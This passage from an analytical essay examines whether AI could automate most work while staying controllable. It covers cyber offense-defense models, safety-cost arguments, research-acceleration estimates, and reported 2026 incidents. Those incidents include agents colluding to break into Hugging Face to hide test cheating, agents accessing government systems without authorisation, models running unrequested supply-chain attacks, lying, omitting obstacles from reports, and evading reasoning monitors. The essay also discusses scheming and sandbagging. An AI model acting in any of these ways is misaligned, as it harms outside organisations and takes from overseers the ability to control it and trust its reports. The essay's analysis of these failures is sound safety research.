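Aschenbrenner's argument depends on one state getting well ahead, but he also thinks China could easily infiltrate American AI companies and steal their algorithms or finished models. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. Rendall and colleagues count Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, among those who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

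Rivals may not need to steal anything, since the best open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity in 2026. With leads that short, the argument that strong offensive capability would be decisive depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months might be enough.

But states with the same model can still differ in power. Brundage expects computing power to be the main constraint on states that are otherwise close behind. A state that can run a million copies of a model can get more research out of it than one that can run ten thousand.

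Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread without the leader losing its lead. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each computation. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. More people can therefore afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same improvements also have a performance effect: the biggest spenders can reach new levels with the money they already have, so they keep discovering new abilities first, even as others gain the older ones.

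The leader's advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, but even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards where AI systems compete directly, because being slightly better may be enough to win. With nuclear weapons, the follower can deter the leader without matching its AI, submarines or drones, as long as it can keep a few warheads safe and deliver them. A persistent lead in AI is therefore much more likely to produce a lasting military edge than a decisive strategic advantage.

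### When both sides invest more

Attackers can have the advantage in one field and defenders in another. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting a weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything that might be weak.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more. It uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. For example, a small army leaves gaps along a border that a larger invading force can move through. Those gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to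 cover the whole border.

A made-up example shows how this could work in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender instantly repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

The attacker can use a flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that at least one of the 100 flaws is usable is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100, or about 63 per cent if *p* is 0.01. As AI improves and *p* rises, the attacker's chance of success at first increases, and at *p* = 0.5 success is almost certain. The chance then falls back to 63 per cent at *p* = 0.99 and to 9.5 per cent at *p* = 0.999.

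Instant repair is the least realistic assumption. If the defender repairs a share *r* of discovered flaws before an attack, the attacker's chance becomes 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *rp*))^100, which gives the results below.

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | All repairs in time | 99% of repairs in time | 90% of repairs in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
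| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 63% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 9.5% | 67% | Nearly 100% |

Slow repair hardly matters when AI is bad at finding flaws, but it matters a great deal once AI is good at it, because the defender then has many more flaws to repair. If both sides found every flaw and the defender repaired a share *r* of them in time, the attacker's chance of success would be 1 − *r*^100. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the defender would have to repair about 999 of every 1,000 flaws in time. AI could therefore get better at finding flaws without the world reaching the point where defence wins.

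Other assumptions also fail, though not always to the attacker's benefit. The number of flaws isn't fixed, since programmers and AI systems keep writing new code. The two searches aren't independent if both sides use similar models, which will tend to find the same flaws. That helps a defender who searches first. Many attacks depend on exploiting several flaws in sequence, so a defender can sometimes stop an attack by fixing just one of them. An attacker who can't find a usable flaw may still trick an employee into revealing a password.

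Better search probably doesn't favour the defender in real software yet, since Claude Mythos 5.2 was still finding flaws in Firefox that earlier searches had missed. Even if the model found unknown flaws as reliably as it rediscovered published ones, *p* would be only about 0.9, and an attacker in the example would almost certainly succeed despite instant repair.

### Time to prepare

One side may get better tools before the other. Suppose the defender has a new model that finds 99 per cent of the flaws while the attacker still has an old one that finds 10 per cent. With instant repair, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw is 9.5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if both have the new model. Defenders who get the model first can repair the flaws it finds before attackers get it.

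Toner calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that stopping a dangerous capability from spreading gets steadily harder as the cost of reproducing it falls, and that society should instead prepare between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

Pilz and colleagues reach a similar view from their model of falling costs. The companies that spend the most will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, so governments can learn about those capabilities early by requiring these companies to test their models and share the results. The companies can also use their stronger models to find flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Brundage describes a similar "intermediate period" and wants standards that would lengthen it. For instance, developers might have to assess the added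 risk before publishing a model's weights, or give notice before releasing a model that made certain dangerous tasks too easy.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly people can repair flaws. In 2026, early access to Mythos Preview helped defenders find flaws, but repairs lagged behind. The figure of fewer than 1 per cent fully patched dates from the start of that effort, so it is better evidence of the backlog's size than of how fast people cleared it. Users also have to install each fix before attackers work out what it changed, as GLM-5.3 did cheaply with Firefox. A hospital with old equipment may take much longer to install a fix than someone whose browser updates automatically.

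The delay would have to be longer in biology. A software company can send the same fix to millions of machines, but protecting people from a new pathogen might require detecting it, developing a vaccine, manufacturing doses and persuading people to take them. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have such a large advantage in biotechnology that even defenders with better models would struggle. In that case, they want governments to look for dangerous capabilities early and restrict their spread. More time would help only if governments used it to prepare, for example by building laboratories and vaccine factories.

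## Is there a level at which AI does most work and can still be controlled?

Even without attackers, the intermediate outcome could fail, because AI capable enough to do most jobs may be too capable for people to keep within what they have authorised. Whether there is a level of capability at which AI can do most work and still be controlled depends on how well people can supervise it as well as on the AI itself.

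### The safety range

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is very useful for safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. The idea comes from a simple model that places AI systems on a single scale of power, which combines their abilities with the tools and access people give them. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or used so far, and the developer's safety range ends at the most powerful system it could build and use safely. The developer is in danger once its frontier passes the end of that range.

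Safety progress extends the range, for example through better ways to shape a system's motives or tighter limits on what it can access. Risk evaluation is how the developer finds out where the range ends, and capability restraint keeps the developer from going past that point. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is like a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is like a weak torch for finding it, and capability restraint is like standing still until it has melted.

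The intermediate outcome requires the capability needed for broad automation (*A*) to be below the top of the safety range (*S*). AI between those levels can do most work and remain under control. Both levels can change. Businesses might lower *A* by reorganising work so that less capable AI can do it. Better safeguards raise *S*, and a new training method that makes systems harder to understand could lower it. *S* also depends on how much risk people accept. Carlsmith notes that the model works with any chosen probability of failure, but a stricter standard shortens the safety range.

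Carlsmith wants society to use AI at this level rather than stay there permanently. His main hope is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that such a system can be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do that research too. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research AI first and have its help with the rest. If they couldn't, that help might make it possible. Carlsmith also considers getting this research from AI that may be scheming, which means hiding its aims while it looks for ways to gain power, but only until the research makes it possible to rule scheming out.

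He lists many ways the plan could fail. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and a scheming system could sabotage its work or pretend to be less able than it is. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers may also spend too little on the work, or have too little time for it even with excellent AI researchers, which is why he still wants capability restraint.

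Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that a single scale is a crude way to describe AI. He says the model extends to many dimensions, where developers aim to avoid unsafe regions instead of staying below a line. For broad automation, this change matters more than he suggests. On a single scale, AI passes through every lower level on its way up, so it would reach a useful and safe level before the dangerous ones. With many dimensions, AI can become dangerous in one area while it is still bad at most jobs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity when the best AI agents could complete fewer than a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Extra dimensions also give developers more ways to avoid danger, though there may be few in cybersecurity because the useful and harmful skills overlap so much.

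Control is also hard to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt it. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The gap can grow without control failing if existing safeguards have a wide margin, and it may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. They add that quite limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

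### How the cost of safety changes

Even if control is possible, businesses may find it too expensive. People who work on AI risk use the term "safety tax" for the extra money and effort that safety requires. Some imagine devoting a constant share of resources to safety forever, while others imagine solving the alignment problem once and then devoting nothing more to it. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats both as special cases of a tax that varies with how capable the AI is.

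For AI, he expects the risk to rise and then fall. He thinks systems about as able as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. A rogue system would struggle to build a power base, and a secret research laboratory would need too much computing power to stay hidden. The rogue system might instead try to steer an AI company from inside, but the company could watch for that. Strongly superintelligent AI would be far more dangerous if it were misaligned, but by then researchers and earlier AI systems would have worked out much of the theory and practice of making it safe.

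The cost would therefore peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. At that stage, AI might be speeding up capability research much more than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in any of this.

If he is right, AI would do most human work at a level just below the one where control is most expensive, which would give people a reason to stay there. But his estimate covers only existential risk, and AI near the human level could do enough smaller damage to make control expensive. His reassurance about AI companies also assumes that the companies notice what their systems are doing.

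### Work that people can check

Much paid work consists of short tasks whose results someone can check, such as matching invoices to orders or correcting a formula in a spreadsheet. AI can do these tasks without planning far ahead, and a person or a simple program can catch many mistakes before they cause harm. If enough jobs break down into such tasks, AI could do a large share of the work without anyone having to trust its judgement.

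Limits on permissions add protection that doesn't depend on the system's motives. Software that drafts letters doesn't need to be able to send them, and an assistant that compares suppliers doesn't need the company's bank details. Drexler's bounded services apply the same idea to whole systems.

Businesses also have their own reasons to want control. Carlsmith points out that AI that cheats on its tasks or flatters its users is a nuisance in any line of work, so companies will spend heavily on detecting both problems. Employers are unlikely to hand over a job if they can't tell whether the AI has done it properly. Automation and control could then advance together, because AI would take over each kind of work only after people had learned to check it.

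Companies might be able to afford even expensive safeguards if they used them sparingly. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If a safe agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 1 per cent of equally sized tasks would raise the total bill by 19 per cent (0.99 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19).

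The saving depends on recognising dangerous tasks in advance. If a cautious company sent 10 per cent of tasks to the expensive agent, its bill would nearly triple, while a careless company would miss some of the dangerous tasks. A harmless task can also become dangerous partway through. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research Australian healthcare spending ran into obstacles and accessed a government statistics service without authorisation, then three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. Nobody sorting tasks by subject would have put that one in the top 1 per cent for risk, so a company would have to sort individual actions as they happened.

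### Work that people have to take on trust

The opposing argument is that short, checkable tasks are the least valuable part of the work. Someone also has to divide up a project, notice that the client asked for the wrong thing, and decide what to do when a supplier goes bankrupt. An employer that automates only the short tasks still pays people to do all this. To save those wages too, it has to let the AI run for days with access to email, accounts and internal records, which removes most of the limits on the AI's permissions.

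Some results are also hard for anyone to check. Carlsmith divides research into work that people can score with a number, work they can test by experiment or formal proof, and conceptual work, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly hopeful about automating experimental research, because science has a good record of telling good work from bad. Philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record. A company's strategy is somewhere in between. Profits will eventually show whether it worked, but that may take years, and many other things also affect profits.

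When people can't judge the result, they have to judge the process that produced it. They might study how the system behaves on tasks they can check, or examine its internal workings, and assume it behaves the same way on tasks they can't check. Carlsmith thinks this can provide real evidence, but a scheming system could distort it by behaving well when it expects to be inspected.

Checking the result can also miss the harm altogether. An agent could deliver an excellent report on healthcare spending after breaking into a government website to get the data. The employer's interest in good work does not fully protect outsiders from harm the agent does while producing it.

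This argument doesn't show that the level is impossible, because automation can be broad without including the most valuable tasks. AI could do the tasks that people can check, and people could do the rest. But the same model could usually do more if its owner gave it more time and access, so each business would always be tempted to loosen its restrictions. Staying at the level would depend on how people used AI, and a fixed limit on its capabilities would not be enough by itself.

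### Breaches in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how current systems behave on long and difficult tasks. OpenAI's July test, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, is by far the best documented. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's customer data and products were unaffected.

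About a week after the attack, OpenAI learned what its agents had done. Hugging Face had already announced a breach by then. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. This makes Cotton-Barratt's expectation that AI companies would spot a rogue system inside the company look optimistic, although these agents had no apparent plan to take over the company.

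They seem to have had the much pettier aim of hiding that they had cheated on a test. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and almost all the problems the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had soon found a way to get the answers by cheating. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off the answers as honest work. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how the agents had reached their answers.

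An AI system therefore doesn't need a long-term goal to do serious damage. Barak and Edelman would class a security exercise as a short-term task, but this one still led to days of coordinated intrusion. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. One noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Outsiders know this much because OpenAI gave some of them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR wants later investigators to have much more access, including permission to run the models themselves and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Writing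 personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured an outside contractor's test environment and left it connected to the internet. The Australian statistics service that OpenAI's agent entered held aggregate figures and no individual claims, but the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the intrusion.

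AISI then deliberately looked for such behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. Astra still completed some after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

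The figures don't give the rate to expect in an office. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the rise from one model to the next may come from weaker models trying and failing. But Astra also engaged in other kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate. UA.News, relaying a report by Live Science, says AISI recorded unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents that were real rather than simulated in 10 of 122 runs.

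Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement if a person reads and understands the question. But in a business with thousands of agents, that person might soon approve everything or let a program answer.

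In December 2025, AISI had reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Some of the change in its findings since then must come from better tests, because AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to design the new ones. The break-ins at real organisations suggest that the models changed as well.

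In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet requirements for staying within its task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI had thus built a model that was more useful for automation, but could not trust it to work more independently.

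The decision supports both sides. A leading company found a control problem before release and gave up revenue because of it, much as the optimistic argument predicts. But the decision also suggests that by September 2026 OpenAI's most capable AI had exceeded the safety range, at least by the company's own standard.

### Safeguards and newer models

Most of these breaches happened in tests with weakened safeguards, so they are better evidence of what the models tend to do than of what customers would experience. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same kind of problem. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted its security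 team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI now requires that monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company has also isolated its test systems more strictly, briefly paused some training, and started rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. The last change addresses the agents' persistence, which caused much of their behaviour.

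These are OpenAI's own results, and it improved its monitor with hindsight, so the monitor may do less well against a new kind of misconduct. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough for broad automation. Suppose an agent without safeguards would commit a serious breach in 1 of every 1,000 demanding jobs. Safeguards that cut the rate a hundredfold would leave 1 in 100,000, and an economy that gave AI 10 million such jobs a day would still have about 100 serious breaches daily. The breaches might also cluster, because agents can recruit each other, as they did in July.

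Anthropic has been more reassuring about its own models. It rated the risk from misalignment as low in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September. In November Help Net Security described fewer attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 to get out of a restricted environment ("sandbox-breaking"). The low rating is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and occasional breaches like those it disclosed in July could still happen even if the risk of catastrophe is low.

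So far, this level looks attainable where people keep permissions narrow, monitor the work closely and can check the results. Control looks much less secure when agents work alone for days on problems they may be unable to solve. Broad automation could start with the safer work, but many of the savings employers hope for are in the long, difficult tasks that agents would do alone.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not clearly improve matters. It came out in November, less than two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. A more capable model with the same tendencies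 can also do more harm when it misbehaves.

The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI says such monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Zvi accepts that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts for now. If they stop catching these attempts, a developer could exceed its safety range without its tests showing it.

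## Would AI that automates AI research carry capability past the intermediate level?

Safeguards that work for one generation of AI may fail for the next, so the intermediate outcome would be much harder to maintain if new generations arrived faster. They might arrive faster because improving AI is a job, in which people think of ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI that can do most paid work can presumably do much of this job too, and each improvement would then make it a better researcher.

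The mathematician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that it might not, because good ideas may become harder to find or research may run short of something AI can't supply.

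### What the argument assumes

For capability to run away in this way, AI has to do nearly all of the research, including choosing what to try, and companies have to let it. The extra labour has to speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. The improvements also have to reach the capabilities that would end the intermediate outcome. An AI system that became very good at making AI cheaper to run, but no better at anything else, would not gain the ability to win a war or escape its owners' control.

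The argument also depends on the order of events. If AI automates research before the rest of the economy, capability could pass the intermediate level while most firms are still working out how to use earlier models, in which case the world would skip that level. If it automates research late, as Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett expect, there would be a period of broad automation first.

AI might automate AI research either before or after it automates most other work. Research could come first because much of it is programming, which AI does well, and because an AI company can use a new model internally the day it is ready. But research also takes judgement about which questions are worth asking, and AI could do many ordinary jobs without that judgement.

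Automating AI research is also a different event from quickly reaching dangerous capability. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set a threshold for each. A company has automated most of its research when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. The higher threshold is AI that can quickly improve itself or other AI, for example within a year, until it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The AI would have to make these improvements with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues think the world may never cross the higher threshold.

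People use "recursive self-improvement" for almost any point along this path. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same.

### A model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The model is:

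growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves and researchers use up the easy ideas.

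While people do the research, *A* can keep growing at a steady rate only if *L* keeps growing too. Each doubling of *L* then supports *λ*/*β* doublings of *A*. Most industries work this way. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that, across many products and firms, research effort has risen while each unit of effort has achieved less. It adds that progress can still speed up in calendar time if effort grows faster than difficulty.

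If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

If *β* is 1 and *λ* is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If *λ* is 0.7, each takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long. These changes compound with each doubling. The table shows how long it would take to improve the software about a thousandfold if the first doubling takes six months.

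| *λ*/*β* (with *β* = 1) | Change with each doubling | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | None | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 23% more time | 3.2 years | 15 years |

Taken literally, the model with a ratio of 1.2 produces infinitely many doublings in just under four years. That can't happen, since no program running on a pocket calculator will ever match a human expert. The ratio therefore has to fall at some point, and how much AI improves before then matters a great deal.

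How sharp the acceleration is depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which the ratio doesn't determine. If *λ* were 0.3 and *β* 0.25, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only about 3 per cent less time than the last.

### Estimates of the ratio

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) made the most detailed attempt to estimate this ratio, which they call *r*. They start from work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho on computer vision, where each doubling in the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. They then adjust that figure for the ways automated AI research would differ.

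| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

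They give a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60 per cent. But much of this rests on judgement. For example, they double the starting figure because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

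Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method, dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. By one estimate, efficiency tripled each year. Staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled too, so the ratio is about 1. They also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would give a ratio of about 2.1. The evidence is therefore compatible with progress that speeds up, slows down or does neither.

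Davidson and Houlden expect any acceleration to be temporary. They guess that after AI takes over the research, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 before reaching its limit, and they assume that *r* falls steadily along the way. With their middle values, *r* would drop from 1.2 to 1 after about seven doublings, and each later doubling would take longer than the last.

Their forecast is still dramatic, mainly because they expect progress to speed up sharply as soon as AI takes over the research. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This would produce 900 times as much thinking but far less than 900 times as much progress, because the systems would duplicate work and share the same computers. A simple calculation gave them a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, and surveys of AI researchers gave between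 10 and 28. They chose 8 as their middle value because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, about half of which came from better software and half from more computing power. They stress that the exact numbers shouldn't be trusted.

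### Is computing power the bottleneck?

An AI company can copy its AI researchers for the cost of running them, but it has to build any extra data centres. Suppose it has enough chips for 50 large experiments a week. A thousand researchers could choose those 50 experiments better than ten could, but a million might not choose them much better than a thousand. If labour and experiments are strong complements in this sense, the number of experiments will soon limit research, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research will weaken however many AI researchers there are.

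Davidson and Houlden take a middle position. They assume that each doubling of labour raises research output by the same proportion, even if computing power stays fixed, and that labour accounts for half of progress. Their middle values for *λ* and *β*, 0.6 and 0.25, would give a ratio of 2.4 if research needed only labour. With fixed computing power, the ratio is halved to 1.2 because labour accounts for only half of progress.

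The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour accounts for half of progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes to research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour accounts for a third of progress, the same values of *λ* and *β* give a ratio of 0.8, and progress slows down. But the estimate covers the cost of particular models, not a company's whole research budget, so it can't establish labour's share of progress.

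Erdil and Barnett doubt that software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Companies behave as if experiments are valuable. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. Some methods also work only at large scale, so researchers without bigger machines might never find out which ones do.

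However, better researchers waste fewer experiments. They test ideas on smaller models, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers thought they would make progress only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests computing power limits progress only weakly, but they were guessing about conditions close to today's. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and no more chips than today would be far outside their experience.

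Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by looking at how companies responded to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cleaner experiment, in which a company randomly gives some teams more labour and others more computing power. This would be expensive with human staff, but a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead, or ask managers how much faster they would work with twice as much of each.

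Training new models also takes time, but Davidson and Houlden think this matters less than one might expect. A company could use some of its software improvements to shorten training instead of making the next model better. When they added this to their simulation, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could still delay the most extreme outcomes.

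Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, which makes AI better and brings in still more revenue. This loop is slower because it requires new factories, power stations and data centres. It also meets political resistance, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

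### How much research AI does now

Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have commercial reasons to make their AI look useful.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index that sorts its research by how much of the work Claude does. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it under human supervision. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced OpenAI's chart of how much its researchers spend on AI.

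| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models to rate the work |
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers' decisions | 50% for models from 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
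| AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | Near zero in February 2026 | About $600 a day in late August 2026 | OpenAI |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company's own work has changed. Writing code is only part of research, and a company can produce far more code without making far more discoveries. Spending is an even less direct measure. At $600 a day, it comes to about $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently thinks the help is worth a great deal, but the chart doesn't show what the spending produced. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

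The index of work that Claude leads comes closest to the quantity in the growth model, but Anthropic's models rated the work and may overstate Claude's contribution. The 26 per cent could also be the easiest quarter of the work. If people still have to do the hardest tenth of the research, the whole process may move only as fast as they do. OpenAI's intern has a similar limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

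Kirgis and colleagues provided a rare independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the results fit the idea that AI can run experiments before it can be trusted to interpret them.

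In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain why the gap is hard for outsiders to fill. Most tests cover software engineering but not choosing research ideas, and it's unclear how much an AI with a high score speeds up real work. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how spending is split between staff and computing, and whether AI helps safety teams as much as teams that make models more capable. Comparing those teams would help test Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that AI might speed up safety research less than capability research.

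### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

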